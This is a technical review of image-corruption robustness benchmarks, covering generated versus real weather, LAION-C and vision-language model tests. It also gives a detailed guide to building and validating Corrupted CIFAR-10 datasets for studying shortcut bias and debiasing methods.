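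Scores on generated fog correlated weakly with scores on real fog, at 0.349. With 26 models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.65. Generated frost was a better guide to real fog than generated fog. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect models in similar ways. Distance may also explain the result, because a street scene contains objects from a few metres to hundreds of metres away. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to test depth-aware corruptions, which would help settle the question.

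They conclude from the average correlation of 0.759 that generated corruptions are a reliable proxy, so researchers need not photograph real bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a related benchmark, repeats the ACDC analysis and reaches the same conclusion. The data support a weaker claim. A correlation measures how similarly two tests rank models, and a model can rank first on both and still fail badly in real snow. Unlike the 2020 study, this analysis also doesn't correct for accuracy in clear weather. A better network will label roads more accurately in both generated and real snow, which raises the correlation even if the two kinds of snow have nothing in common. The same effect should have raised the correlation for fog, which makes its 0.349 look worse.

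Performance on the worst of the 15 corruptions predicted the ACDC results slightly better than average performance did, which is another reason to report the largest drop. ACDC has no frost, so the study provides no evidence about frost on a real lens or windscreen.

### Making generated weather more realistic

Some newer benchmarks adjust their weather to match real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for models that count people in crowds, measures two properties of real snowy pictures and two of real rainy ones, and requires each synthetic severity to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This guards against unrealistically strong snow, but as the paper acknowledges, it does not establish that models would rank the same way in real weather. *FogDrive* (2026), a driving-simulator dataset with fog at three calibrated densities, also recommends confirming any result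 on real measurements.

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that training only on physically modelled synthetic fog did not match training on real fog either. Training on synthetic fog first and then on real fog beat real fog alone by at most 0.0117 in mean average precision, a detection score that runs from 0 to 1.

Researchers still use generated weather because labeled real test pictures are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, the real test set that Sakaridis and colleagues released in 2017, has 101 pictures. A classifier that got 80% of 101 pictures right would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, more than the difference between most competing methods.

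### Models that have already seen the defects

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar defects when they were trained only on ImageNet. Many current models train on hundreds of millions of web pictures, including noisy, blurred and foggy ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such a model may score well because it has seen these defects in training, not because it can handle new ones.

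They offer three pieces of evidence. They easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a large public collection of captioned web pictures. The FID, a standard measure of the distance between image collections, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their new test. Many models scored nearly equally well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on the new test varied widely.

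The new test, LAION-C, applies six highly artificial distortions at five strengths to ImageNet pictures from 16 broad classes. To check that the distorted pictures were still recognizable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large web-trained model on the distortions. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2 | 80.6 |
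| Vertical lines | Bent line segments replace the image | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Strips and colour channels shift sideways | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares differ sharply in brightness | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover the object | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Patches of other pictures cover the object | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| None (clean pictures) | | 99.8 | 99.2 |

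The extra training recovered most of the lost accuracy, which shows that the pictures still contained the information the model needed. It also shows how much a model gains from training on a test's exact distortions. Li and colleagues suspect that web-trained models have this advantage on ImageNet-C.

The difficulty of LAION-C is weaker evidence than it seems that its distortions are unfamiliar to models. Li and colleagues set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a particular model would do no better than guessing. LAION-C would therefore be hard even for a model that had seen similar pictures. The FID and the searches show that ImageNet-C resembles web pictures, but they don't measure how much of any model's score comes from that resemblance.

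A test full of corruptions already familiar to a model is a poor measure of how it copes with the unexpected. When choosing a model for foggy roads, however, earlier exposure to fog is an advantage, and LAION-C doesn't help with that choice because it contains no weather. Like ImageNet-C-bar, it checks whether robustness extends beyond a familiar list of corruptions.

### How people compare

Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a dark laboratory. The participants saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 classes, giving 11,400 answers in total. The best models did about as well as the best person on mosaic, glitched and vertical-line pictures, and far better on the other three distortions. At the strongest setting of vertical lines, people still beat every model.

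Models have improved a lot since 2017, when Geirhos and colleagues found that people were far better at recognizing noisy pictures. But the newer comparison is between the best of 58 models and the best of 19 students, on distortions that neither would encounter outdoors, so it gives no direct evidence on whether people or models see better through fog.

The models' mistakes also differ from people's. Li and colleagues measured how often a model and a person fail on the same pictures and found values from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They suspect that models use cues such as background pixels, which would help on a test that covers the object but might fail when bad weather changes the whole scene.

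### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them on BENCH-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions. They applied 19 corruption types at five severities to each picture and left the question and answer options unchanged.

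Accuracy fell for every model, by 4.0 points for Falcon2 and by 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, which had the highest accuracy on clean pictures (66.7%). The average drop of 7.2 points combines changes in both directions:

| Answer on the clean picture | Answer on the corrupted picture | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

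Corruption made 23% of the models' right answers wrong and 10% of their wrong answers right. These corrections help explain why mild corruption can sometimes raise a model's accuracy, but they are not necessarily a sign of better vision. If blur makes a model switch at random from a wrong answer to one of the three other options, it will pick the right one a third of the time.

A right answer can also become less secure without changing. Sui and colleagues measure the mismatch between a model's confidence and its correctness as

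$$C=\big|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer is right}]-p_{\max}\big|$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the model's chosen option and the bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If fog lowers the probability of a right answer from 90% to 55%, accuracy stays the same but $C$ rises from 0.10 to 0.45.

This hidden loss was small on average. Among answers that stayed right, $C$ rose by 0.019, so the chosen option lost about two percentage points of probability. Sui and colleagues also combine the change in $C$ with the change in the model's uncertainty in one number, the Robustness Alignment Score. For each of the 13 models, this score is within 0.018 of the change in accuracy (as a fraction), so it is more useful for studying individual answers than for ranking models.

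BENCH-C exaggerates how often corruption matters in everyday use. Sui and colleagues began with 4,000 questions from six existing tests and kept those on which three small models tended to change their answers as corruption increased. On an unselected test, with a different model, Saxena and colleagues found an average loss of only about two points. BENCH-C is good for finding weaknesses, and blur was the type of corruption that did the most damage to answers that had been right. Its corruptions are all artificial and come one at a time, whereas a camera in a storm may face rain, darkness and motion blur together.

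### Reading a good or a bad score

Generated snow is a reasonable way to narrow down a list of segmentation models for snowy streets, but generated fog is a poor way to narrow it down for foggy ones. A tester with street pictures should use a depth-aware version of the fog. Suppose a traffic camera has to recognize vehicles 10 to 60 m away when visibility is 100 m. The lens receives 74% of the light from a vehicle at 10 m and 17% from one at 60 m. On a large picture that contains pure white, the five fog severities of ImageNet-C leave 40% to 25% of the contrast, equivalent to distances of only 31 to 46 m. A model could do well at every severity and still miss the vehicles at 60 m.

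Someone should look at the images before a bad score counts against a model. The failure may not matter in practice if the fog has changed a close-up in a way no real weather would. But if people easily recognize the object and the model does not, the model has a real weakness, even if the generated weather is crude.

Tests on generated images can't measure a classifier's error rate in real weather. Measuring it requires labelled photographs taken in bad weather with the camera in question, and clear-weather photographs of the same places to separate the effect of weather from that of an unfamiliar location. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, about 400 photographs reduce the margin of error to four percentage points. The photographs should come from many different days, because 400 frames from one foggy morning are close to a single observation.

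## Building a biased dataset from corruptions

A bias test needs corrupted training pictures, which the experimenter has to generate or take from a dataset that somebody else generated. The procedure of Nam and colleagues comes to six steps:

1. Choose as many corruptions as there are classes, which means ten for CIFAR-10.
2. Pair each corruption with one class.
3. Choose a severity.
4. Choose the conflict ratio.
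5. Corrupt every training picture once, usually with the corruption of its own class and, in the share of cases set by the conflict ratio, with one of the other nine.
6. Corrupt the test pictures to make an unbiased test set.

Researchers have made these choices differently, and at least four different datasets now go by the name Corrupted CIFAR-10.

### The formula and the counts

Let $y$ be the class of a training picture, $b$ its corruption, $g(y)$ the corruption paired with class $y$, and $r$ the conflict ratio. With ten corruptions, the probability of a corruption given the class is

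$$p(b\mid y)=\begin{cases}1-r & \text{if } b=g(y)\\[4pt] \dfrac{r}{9} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each class. At a ratio of 1%, 50 of the frog pictures are conflicting. Four of the nine wrong corruptions appear on five of these pictures each, and the other five corruptions appear on six each.

| Conflict ratio | Aligned, per class | Conflicting, per class | Per class and wrong corruption | Conflicting, all classes | Uncertainty left about the class |
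|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,975 | 25 | 2 or 3 | 250 | 0.06 bits |
| 1% | 4,950 | 50 | 5 or 6 | 500 | 0.11 bits |
| 2% | 4,900 | 100 | 11 or 12 | 1,000 | 0.20 bits |
| 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 27 or 28 | 2,500 | 0.44 bits |

The last column is the entropy $H(y\mid b)$. If corruption and class were independent, it would be 3.32 bits, the entropy of ten equally likely classes.

The formula gives the probability of the corruption given the class, but a network that takes the shortcut uses the probability of the class given the corruption. On CIFAR-10 the two probabilities are equal because all classes have the same size. They differ when class sizes are unequal. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cats paired with frost and 10,000 dogs paired with fog, and the conflict ratio is 5%. Frost then covers 950 cats and 500 dogs, so a frosted picture shows a cat only 66% of the time, while a foggy one shows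 a dog 99.5% of the time. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves for two classes that both values of a bias attribute can predict their classes almost perfectly only if each value is about as common as its class. Anyone who applies the recipe to another dataset should first cut the classes to equal size.

At a conflict ratio of 1%, the aligned group of each class has 891 times as many pictures as each of its conflicting groups. De Moura Matos and colleagues, whose 2026 method still assumes this design, offset the imbalance by weighting the pictures during training. An aligned picture gets a weight of about 0.1 and a conflicting one a weight of 90, so that all 100 combinations of class and corruption count equally. Such methods require a corruption label for each training picture, so the program that builds the dataset should save the corruption and its severity with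 the class label.

### Choosing the corruptions and pairing them with classes

The ten corruptions have to be easy to tell apart, because two that looked the same would point to two classes instead of one. Nam and colleagues found that a network could distinguish even similar corruptions. They trained it to identify the corruption, using data in which the corruption was unrelated to the object. Accuracy was 99.8% on their second set, which has four kinds of noise and five kinds of blur, and 99.6% on their first, which includes the weather corruptions.

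The tenth condition in the second set is no corruption. One class therefore appears almost only in clean pictures, and a network that relies on the shortcut would assign most clean photographs to that class. In the first set, every training picture is corrupted, so clean photographs are unfamiliar to the network.

Corruptions also differ in how much information about the object they preserve. Some mainly mark the image and remove little of this information. Reducing contrast shrinks all differences between pixels by the same factor, so stretching them again restores nearly everything, with some loss from rounding. Added brightness does almost as little damage, except in light areas that turn pure white.

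Other corruptions destroy information. If pixelation replaces four neighbouring pixels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with their average, the result is four pixels of 0.4. Four pixels that were 0.4 to begin with give the same result, so no program can tell the two cases apart afterwards. In *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020) count blur, elastic distortion, JPEG compression and pixelation as irreversible. Their method alters training pictures to remove the misleading cue, but they note that these corruptions cannot always be separated from the underlying image.

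Frost, fog and snow fall between the two groups. They erase detail where they turn pixels white and otherwise mostly lower the contrast. The dogs paired with spatter in the first set look wet at severity 3 and are partly hidden under mud at severity 4.

The pairing of classes with corruptions decides which classes lose the most detail. In the first set, cats go with brightness and ships with pixelation. A network trains on 4,950 cats in nearly full detail but 4,950 ships with their fine detail averaged away, so it may learn to recognize cats more easily than ships, whatever debiasing method it uses. The recipe gives no reason for choosing one pairing over another. Drawing the pairing at random would keep the experimenter from picking a convenient one, and repeating the experiment with several pairings would show how much the score depends on it.

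### Choosing the severity

A stronger corruption is easier for a network to detect, and Nam and colleagues found that a network is misled only by a bias that is easier to learn than the object. They tested four severity levels, and the plain model's accuracy on the unbiased test set fell with each increase. They attribute this to a stronger bias, but a stronger corruption also hides more of the object, which lowers accuracy even without bias. Training a second network at the same severity, with corruption and class unrelated, separates the two effects.

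A weak corruption may not bias the network, which would leave a debiasing method nothing to correct. But on 32-pixel pictures the top severities can make an object unrecognizable, and no method can fix that. Looking at a few dozen pictures of each corruption before training is a quick way to check. If people can't name the object in many of the pixelated ships, for example, the severity is too high or pixelation is a poor choice.

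### Choosing the conflict ratio

The usual conflict ratios are 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. Corruption and class become independent only at 90%, where each corruption appears on a tenth of the images in every class, so even a ratio of 5% leaves a very strong bias.

Darlow and colleagues went to the other extreme and built a version with no conflicting pictures. The intended rule, "frogs are the animals with this shape", then fits the training data exactly as well as "frogs are the pictures with this corruption". A method can succeed only by making an assumption that doesn't come from the data, and theirs assumes that the easier cue to learn is the wrong one.

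When there are few conflicting pictures, their variety matters as much as their share of the training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) varied the two separately in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*. They took conflicting pictures from a dataset where these made up either 1% or 5% of the total, and put either about two or 128 of them in every batch of 256. Accuracy on the unbiased test set was 36.7% with about two per batch from the larger pool, and 33.1% with 128 per batch from the smaller pool. The network could memorize the few conflicting pictures in the smaller pool without learning much about the objects.

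Lowering the share of conflicting pictures from 5% to 1% therefore strengthens the shortcut and also leaves only 50 pictures per class that show an object without its usual corruption. An experimenter who wants to study only the strength of the link could keep the number of conflicting pictures fixed and change the number of aligned ones, though the size of the training set would then vary.

### Corrupting the training pictures

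The program can draw a corruption for each picture independently from the formula, or it can fix the counts beforehand. Independent draws at a ratio of 1% give 50 conflicting pictures per class on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so one class might get 40 and another 60. Fixed counts avoid this variation. They matter most at 0.5%, where each wrong corruption averages only two or three pictures per class and independent draws will often leave it with one or none.

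Each picture should be corrupted once, before training, and the files should then stay the same. If the program corrupted the pictures again in every pass, the few frogs whose corruption conflicts with the bias would return with new fog or noise each time, giving them more variety than in other experiments. Nam and colleagues did apply random crops and mirroring to the stored pictures during training, which leaves both the object and its corruption recognizable. The pictures should not be saved as JPEGs, because the compression would blur the difference between the class paired with JPEG corruption and the others.

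The quickest test of the finished set is a table counting the images in each of the 100 combinations of class and corruption. Every row should add up to 5,000, the ten large numbers should each be in a different column, and the other 90 should be nearly equal.

Debiasing methods also need pictures for tuning. A random tenth of the biased training set has the same pairing of classes and corruptions as the rest, so at a ratio of 1%, a network that recognizes only the corruption scores 99% on it. Tuning a debiasing method on that score favors the shortcut. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures alone would be a better guide, but a tenth of the training set contains only about 50 of them. A separate balanced tuning set solves the problem, though it gives the method information that the recipe was meant to withhold. A paper should state which of these options it used.

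### Building the test set

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class. Splitting each class evenly over ten corruptions gives 100 pictures for each pair of class and corruption, or 1,000 aligned pictures and 9,000 conflicting ones in total. The accuracy on a single pair, such as trucks in fog, has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, compared with about one point for all 9,000 conflicting pictures. Corrupting every test picture in all ten ways would instead give 1,000 pictures per pair, and the results would no longer depend on which pictures received which corruption.

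If $A$ is the accuracy on aligned pictures and $K$ the accuracy on conflicting ones, the accuracy on the unbiased set is

$$U=0.1\,A+0.9\,K$$

so $U$ can never be lower than $0.9K$. This makes a useful check on published numbers. In Nam and colleagues' results for the mildest severity of the first set, the plain model has 35.4% on the unbiased set and 44.2% on the conflicting set. The second figure implies at least 39.8% on the unbiased set, so at least one of the two is wrong or the two test sets do not match.

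With fewer classes, aligned pictures make up a larger share of the unbiased set. With two classes they make up half of it, so a network that recognizes only the bias attribute scores 50%. For this reason, Lee and colleagues used the unbiased set for Corrupted CIFAR-10 but only conflicting pictures for a two-class dataset of faces.

*CosFairNet* (2024) describes another test set, the inverted set, which swaps the training set's shares of aligned and conflicting pictures. After training on 99% aligned pictures, the test has 99% conflicting ones. Suppose a network gets every aligned picture right and 20% of the conflicting ones. It scores 28% on the unbiased set, 20% on the conflicting set and 20.8% on the inverted set. If 5% of the training pictures were conflicting, the same accuracies on aligned and conflicting pictures would give 24% on the inverted set, because the test set changes with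 the training ratio. Inverted-set scores at different conflict ratios are therefore not comparable.

Darlow and colleagues add a test that holds the bias attribute constant. They use the original black-and-white images for coloured digits and the clean CIFAR-10 test set for objects. A network trained on the first corrupted set has never seen a clean picture, so its score on the clean test set reflects both the effect of the bias and the network's robustness to an unfamiliar kind of image.

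### Four datasets with one name

Nam and colleagues built two Corrupted CIFAR-10 sets and labeled them with a superscript 1 or 2. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) keeps the superscripts. Lee and colleagues call the sets Type 0 and Type 1, as does *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2023), so Corrupted CIFAR-10¹ is Type 0 and Corrupted CIFAR-10² is Type 1.

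| Version | Other names | Corruptions | Severity | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Type 0, superscript 1 | Snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic transformation, JPEG compression, pixelation, saturate | Level 4 | 50,000 |
| Second set | Type 1, superscript 2 | Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise; Gaussian, defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur; uncorrupted | Level 4 | 50,000 |
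| Random-draw set | Usually none | Brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise, frost, elastic transformation, Gaussian blur, defocus blur, impulse noise, saturate, pixelation | Strongest of five | About 45,000 |

For the random-draw set, Lee and colleagues drew ten types at random from twenty, the combined size of Nam and colleagues' two sets if the uncorrupted condition is counted. Elsewhere they give the number of types as 15, but that cannot be right, since the draw includes Gaussian blur and saturate, which are among the four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich kept for tuning. The draw left out both snow and fog, which had about a 24% chance of happening, so the only weather types in the downloadable set are frost and brightness.

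A random draw protects against the suspicion that someone picked corruptions to suit a method. This works only once, because everyone who wants comparable results must then use the same ten types. *SelecMix* (2022) takes the dataset from Lee and colleagues' public code repository. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks*, list the same types in the same order with identical picture counts, so their version with frost but neither snow nor fog is the randomly drawn set.

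The random-draw set is also smaller than CIFAR-10's full training set. At a conflict ratio of 1% it has 44,527 aligned and 442 conflicting pictures, and at 0.5% it has 44,832 and 228. Keeping about a tenth of the training pictures for tuning would explain these totals. At 1%, the set has about five conflicting pictures for each pairing of a class with a wrong corruption, compared with 5.6 in a full-size set.

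*Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) uses a fourth version, which keeps eight corruptions from the first set but replaces fog with defocus blur and elastic transformation with frosted glass blur. The next table compares the pairings. Those of the first set come from *BiaSwap* (2021), and those of the random-draw set follow the order in which Lee and colleagues list the corruptions and the classes.

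| Class | First set | Fourth version | Random-draw set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Snow | Snow | Brightness |
| Automobile | Frost | Frost | Contrast |
| Bird | Fog | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise |
| Cat | Brightness | Brightness | Frost |
| Deer | Contrast | Contrast | Elastic transformation |
| Dog | Spatter | Spatter | Gaussian blur |
| Frog | Elastic transformation | Frosted glass blur | Defocus blur |
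| Horse | JPEG compression | JPEG compression | Impulse noise |
| Ship | Pixelation | Pixelation | Saturate |
| Truck | Saturate | Saturate | Pixelation |

It is less certain which corruption goes with which class in the second set. Nam and colleagues list the corruptions without the classes, and if they follow the order of the classes, motion blur would go with horses. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) mentions a dataset in which most car images have motion blur, which may be a different pairing or only a loose example.

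Severity is less certain than the table implies. Nam and colleagues' main results are identical to those for the last of their four severity levels, so their datasets use level 4. *BiaSwap* uses the "highest degree of severity" and gives it as 4, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's scale goes up to 5. If the code counts from 0, the strongest setting is numbered 4, so the number could mean severity 4 or 5. A paper can remove the ambiguity by giving the corruption parameters, such as a fog thickness of 1 for severity 4 or 1.5 for severity 5.

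Many papers write only "Corrupted CIFAR-10" without saying which version they mean. Lee and colleagues use the name for the random-draw set, whereas *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses it for a set with the corruptions of the first set. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, report results at the four usual ratios under the plain name and describe the dataset only in an appendix. When Lee and colleagues ran one debiasing method on three versions at a ratio of 1%, it reached 33.1% on the random-draw set, 41.5% on the first set and 42.3% on the second. The sets differ in severity and size as well as in their corruptions, so this gap of eight or nine points can't be attributed to any one of these differences, but it is large enough to reverse a comparison between two papers that used different versions.

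### Larger pictures and weaker biases

All four versions use the 32-by-32 pictures of CIFAR-10, and results at that size are a poor guide to ordinary photographs. The method works at any size, but ImageNet's classes are too small for it. Each has about 1,300 training pictures, so a conflict ratio of 1% would leave 13 conflicting pictures per class, one or two for each wrong corruption. The 50 validation pictures per class would leave five for each pair of class and corruption.

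An experimenter can avoid this problem by merging related ImageNet classes, such as several breeds of dog, into ten broad ones. If each broad class combines four ImageNet classes, it has about 5,000 training pictures, as in CIFAR-10, and 200 test pictures. Corrupting each test picture in all ten ways gives 200 test pictures for every pair of class and corruption. The program needs the severity settings for large pictures, and the resulting scores would not be comparable with published ones.

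The recipe also produces a kind of bias that Kuang and colleagues call a diagonal distribution, after the diagonal of large numbers in a table of classes against corruptions. They describe a bias by its magnitude and its prevalence. Magnitude is how far the mix of classes among pictures with a given corruption departs from the mix in the whole dataset. Prevalence is the share of pictures whose corruption has a magnitude above some threshold. In Corrupted CIFAR-10 the prevalence is 100%, because every corruption is associated with one class, even in conflicting pictures, where that class is the wrong one.

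Kuang and colleagues propose two other designs, which also work with synthetic datasets. In one, the bias is strong but rare. An experimenter could add frost to 480 pictures of frogs and 20 of other animals and vehicles, then spread the remaining 49,500 pictures over nine corruptions that have no link to any class. Frogs would still make up 96% of the frosted pictures, but only 1% of all pictures would have frost. In the other design, the bias is both weak and rare, and the limiting case is a dataset with no bias at all. An unbiased dataset is worth building too, because people who apply a debiasing method to ordinary data usually don't know whether there is a bias to remove.

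## Checking that the corruption misleads the model

A network trained on a dataset built exactly to the recipe may still ignore the corruptions and learn the objects. Every debiasing method would then look good on that dataset, so comparing them would be pointless. A few ordinary training runs can rule this out before anyone tests a debiasing method.

### Training with and without the bias

The first check is to train two copies of a plain model, one on the biased set and the other on a version in which each corruption covers a tenth of the pictures in every class, and then test both on unbiased data. On the first set at a conflict ratio of 1%, Nam and colleagues measured 22.72% accuracy for the model trained on biased data and 80.00% for the other, averaging three runs with ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network. Both copies need the same design, corruption severity, training length and number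 of pictures, so that the only difference is how corruptions are paired with classes.

A network that used only the corruption would score 10%, and one that lost nothing to the bias would score 80%. The biased network's score was 18% of the way from 10% to 80%. Darlow and colleagues' plain model scored 12.16% when trained with no conflicting pictures.

The mistakes on conflicting pictures help show whether a low score comes from the corruption misleading the network or from the network failing to recognize the objects. If frost was paired with frogs in training, a network that relies on frost will label frosted trucks as frogs. If the network can't recognize the objects, its answers will scatter, and only about one mistake in nine will land on the class paired with the picture's corruption. The closer the share of mistakes that do is to 100%, the more the corruption decides the answer.

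### Swapping the roles

The second check uses the same pictures, but the network now has to name the corruption, and the object becomes the bias attribute. Since 99% of the frosted pictures show frogs, the network could in principle recognize frogs and answer "frost". The table gives the percent accuracy on the unbiased test set at a conflict ratio of 1%. It includes Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit nearly always has its own colour.

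| Dataset | Target | Bias | Biased training | Unbiased training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Object | Corruption | 22.72 | 80.00 | 57.28 |
| First set | Corruption | Object | 98.34 | 99.62 | 1.28 |
| Second set | Object | Corruption | 21.07 | 79.65 | 58.58 |
| Second set | Corruption | Object | 98.64 | 99.80 | 1.16 |
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34 | 96.41 | 46.07 |
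| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97 | 100.0 | 0.03 |

(Nam and colleagues give the 21.07 as 20.71 in their other tables, so one of the two is probably a typing error.)

They call a bias malignant if it lowers a model's accuracy on the unbiased test set, compared with a model trained on unbiased data, and benign if it doesn't. By this definition, the corruption is a malignant bias for a network that learns objects, while the object is a benign bias for a network that learns corruptions. Even the benign bias increased errors, though. In the first set, the network's error rate on corruptions more than quadrupled with biased training data, from 0.38% to 1.66%.

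Nam and colleagues conclude that a bias does harm only when it is easier to learn than the target. With unbiased training data, the same kind of network identifies the corruption 99.62% of the time and the object 80.00% of the time, which supports their view that the corruption is easier to learn.

Those two figures also fit another explanation. On new pictures with the same 1% conflict ratio, a model would be right about 99% of the time by guessing the class from the corruption, and about 80% of the time by recognizing the object. The corruption is therefore a more reliable guide to the label, as well as an easier one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists this as a separate cause of shortcuts, since models tend to rely on a misleading feature when the relevant one is noisier. At a conflict ratio of 20%, the two methods would be about equally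 reliable on the first set.

### How easily networks recognize a corruption

Several studies outside the debiasing literature have also found corruption types easy to tell apart. *GAURA* (2024), a method for restoring damaged images of a scene, reports that a ResNet-18 identified the type of damage with 99.5% accuracy.

Even simple measurements can identify most corruptions. *Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026) describes Robust-GCD, a method for sorting unlabelled pictures when an unknown share of them is corrupted. One part of the method identifies the corruption from 18 types at five severities. It first compares six pixel statistics (noise level, two measures of sharpness, contrast, saturation and brightness), then compares the remaining candidates using the features of a pretrained network. Across 47 test collections, it found the right type every time and the right severity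 in 41. The six statistics alone gave the right type in 44, and the three errors were all zoom blur identified as motion blur.

This is easier than labelling a single picture, because the program compares whole groups of pictures, nearly all at severity 5. The result also depends on the list of candidates. When the corruption was frosted glass blur, which was not on the list, the program chose the mildest brightness change for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

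Wang also tested DINO, a vision model trained without labels that had never seen a biased dataset. DINO turns each picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 pictures had Gaussian noise, the noise affected these lists more than the object did. The nearest neighbour of every noisy picture from an unfamiliar class was another noisy picture, compared with 25% expected by chance.

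But a model may recognize a corruption without being able to name it. *Clarity ChatGPT* (2023), an image restoration system, used CLIP to choose among 16 conditions, including snow, raindrops and no damage. OpenAI's released version of CLIP was right 38.27% of the time, and extra training raised this to 94.57%. The swap test therefore needs the same kind of model as the debiasing experiment, with the same pretraining.

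### What the loss curves look like

Training reduces a classifier's cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Nam and colleagues plotted this loss separately for aligned and conflicting training pictures. Under a malignant bias, the aligned loss quickly fell to almost zero. The conflicting loss rose at first and began to fall only when the aligned loss was near zero.

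The loss on conflicting pictures rises because the network learns to rely on the corruption. An untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 on every picture. Suppose it then learns only which corruption goes with which class, at a conflict ratio of 1%. It minimizes its loss by giving the paired class 99% and each of the other nine about 0.11%. If frost is paired with frogs, its loss is now 0.01 on a frog in frost and 6.80 on a truck in frost, about three times the starting loss. The conflicting pictures then account for 87% of the total loss, though they make up only 1% of the training set, so further training works mostly on them.

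The network has only 500 conflicting pictures to fit and can memorize them, so the later fall in that loss does not prove that it has begun to learn objects.

The swapped task controls for the possibility that rare pictures are slow to learn whatever the bias. Its conflicting pictures are just as rare, yet their loss curve was almost indistinguishable from that of the aligned ones. To draw the curves, the builder should average the loss over all 500 conflicting pictures after each pass through the data, because a batch of 256 contains only two or three of them.

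Darlow and colleagues observed the same switch in an artificial example. They set one pixel in the top row of each handwritten digit to a fixed value, with the pixel's position giving the class. They then compared how strongly the loss responded to the rest of the picture and to the marked positions:

$$\text{GR}=\frac{\lVert \partial L/\partial z_{+}\rVert}{\lVert \partial L/\partial z_{-}\rVert}$$

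Here $L$ is the loss, $z_{+}$ is the ordinary pixels and $z_{-}$ is the pixels that encode the class. The ratio began above 1, partly because there are many more ordinary pixels, and dropped below 1 after 230 training steps. The trained network did no better than chance on the test digits. A corruption covers the whole object, so it is harder to isolate than one pixel, and the same measurement is not possible for frost.

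### Whether the easier cue always comes first

Nam and colleagues' swapped runs show that a harder cue can be almost harmless, but swapping the roles changes the target along with the cue. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, kept the target the same and compared a harder cue with an easier one. They stacked two small pictures, with the target at the bottom and a cue at the top that predicted the label perfectly in training. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer for a picture stops changing. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the cue. With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

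| Target (depth) | Cue (depth) | Accuracy without the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 98.95 |
| Clothing (3.9) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 50.75 |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 98.30 |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 50.48 |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 99.5 |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78 |

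The harder cues did almost no damage. The easier ones ruined the network, except in the last row, where the damage varied widely between runs. Accuracy on held-out pictures that still had the cue was at least 98.9% in every row, so ordinary validation would have missed the problem.

Murali and colleagues also point out that a cue can harm one model but not another. If a white patch sits in the left corner of images of even digits and the right corner of images of odd ones, a fully connected network will use it, but a network that ignores position can't. Anyone who changes the network should therefore repeat the checks.

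*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) presents the strongest challenge. Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on strings of +1 and −1, where one group of positions determined the label and another group formed a cue that usually agreed with the label. Rules that used more positions were harder to learn, so the researchers could set the difficulty of each rule exactly. Even when the cue was nearly as hard to learn as the true rule, the networks learned the true rule substantially more slowly because of it. With some types of rule, the networks learned both at the same time, without the separate phases in Nam and colleagues' curves.

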